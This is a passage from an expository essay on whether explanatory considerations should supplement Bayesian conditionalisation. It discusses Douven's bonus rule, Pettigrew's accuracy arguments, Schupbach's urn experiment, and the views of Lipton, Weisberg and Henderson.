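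The result is evidence that a small bonus can help someone who has to wait until they are 90 per cent sure. But Douven gave the doctors priors that matched how often each diagnosis was true. So, by the reasoning behind Good's theorem, a doctor who conditionalised, and treated each patient when doing so gave the patient the best expected chance of survival, would do at least as well on average as a doctor using any other rule. Douven cites studies finding that doctors do act on thresholds, but the thresholds that gave the best predictions in those studies depended on the expected benefit of treatment.

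Pettigrew argues that being more accurate most of the time is not enough, using the example of a drug with three equally likely effects, two of them slight improvements and the third a disaster. The drug usually helps, but nobody should prescribe it. Some decision theorists allow people to give extra weight to the best or worst outcomes, but even they agree that you shouldn't choose an option that is worse in every possible case. The accuracy-dominance argument for plans relies only on that principle. Pettigrew extends the argument to a lifetime of learning, with any weights on early and late accuracy, so it also covers people who care mainly about the long run.

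Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers found a further advantage for the bonus rule in groups whose members learn from their own evidence and then average their credences with those of like-minded members. Pettigrew replies that averaging departs from conditionalisation. Suppose you and a friend have urns of the same type, and each of you draws a black ball. You both have a credence of 0.75 in "type A", and averaging leaves you there. But if you conditionalise on your friend's draw, which you can infer from her credence, you should move to 0.9. A bonus can partly make up for the evidence lost in averaging, but conditionalising on everyone's evidence wouldn't lose any.

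### How people update

People may already give explanations extra weight. Schupbach interviewed 26 people individually and showed each of them two urns of 40 balls. Urn A held 30 black and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. He tossed a fair coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it without replacement. After each draw, he asked how well each urn explained the draws so far, on a scale from "extremely poor" to "extremely good", and how likely it was that the balls came from urn A.

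Douven and Schupbach then compared statistical models of the participants' credences. A model that used only the correct probabilities accounted for 83 per cent of the variation. Adding the participants' ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90 per cent (χ² = 124.87, p < 0.0001). The larger model also scored better on AIC, a measure that penalises extra variables, by more than 120 points. A gap of 10 is usually enough to dismiss the worse model. When they replaced the ratings with scores calculated from the probabilities, the best of the new models accounted for 86 per cent.

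This is good evidence that the participants didn't simply conditionalise, but weaker evidence that explanation caused the difference. Someone who was too confident in urn A would probably also have overrated it as an explanation, so the ratings may just have measured that confidence again. The calculated scores avoid this problem, but they are functions of the probabilities, so they might only show that people distort probabilities in a regular way.

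Even if explanation did move people's credences, it wouldn't follow that it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people greatly overrated simple explanations. Such findings can still undermine the claim that people are natural Bayesians and suggest habits worth testing. When Douven reanalysed the urn data, he found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate. This favours the habit, but he was comparing them with other participants. If people respond too weakly to evidence, a bonus for good explanations could make them more accurate, but so could conditionalising correctly.

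### Explanation within the probabilities

Many philosophers see no need to choose between explanation and conditionalisation. Pettigrew recalls an evening when he and a friend saw a shadow leave a bathroom they thought was empty. He concluded that his friend's mother had gone in unnoticed, while his friend concluded that it was a ghost. Both could have been conditionalising. His friend may have had a higher prior for ghosts, or may have thought that a ghost, if there was one, would be likely to appear that way. Explanatory judgements can affect the priors, the likelihoods or both.

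Lipton recommended that Bayesians use explanatory considerations to set their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that subjective Bayesians already allow any coherent prior. Someone might, for no reason at all, give the best explanations even higher priors than a person who follows Lipton's advice, and it isn't clear what Lipton would have them change. A more modest version of the proposal uses explanatory considerations as a rule of thumb for estimating probabilities when we have little else to go on.

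Jonathan Weisberg suggests that explanatory considerations could help objective Bayesians choose which division of the possibilities to apply the principle of indifference to. In the earlier raven example, this might favour Ben's prior over Ann's, because the proportion of ravens that are black can help to explain why the ones we saw were black, whereas a sequence only lists their colours. If several divisions remain, Weisberg would take a weighted average of the resulting priors, but he admits that he doesn't know how explanation should determine the weights.

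As Cabrera (2017) argues in *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, some commonly listed explanatory virtues make a theory more informative without making it more probable. Such a virtue could still be a reason to prefer a theory for other purposes, such as choosing what to investigate.

Leah Henderson argued in 2014 that Bayesians might favour better explanations without trying to. Copernicus's theory uses its central claim, that the Earth orbits the Sun, to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy's relies more on additional assumptions. Those assumptions could have been different, so Ptolemy's theory spreads its probability over more possible observations and has a lower likelihood, like the coin of unknown bias in an earlier section. On this view, the bonus rule counts the same merit twice. With the two urns, for example, A explained a black ball better only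 because it made drawing one more probable, and the likelihood of 3/4 already reflects that.
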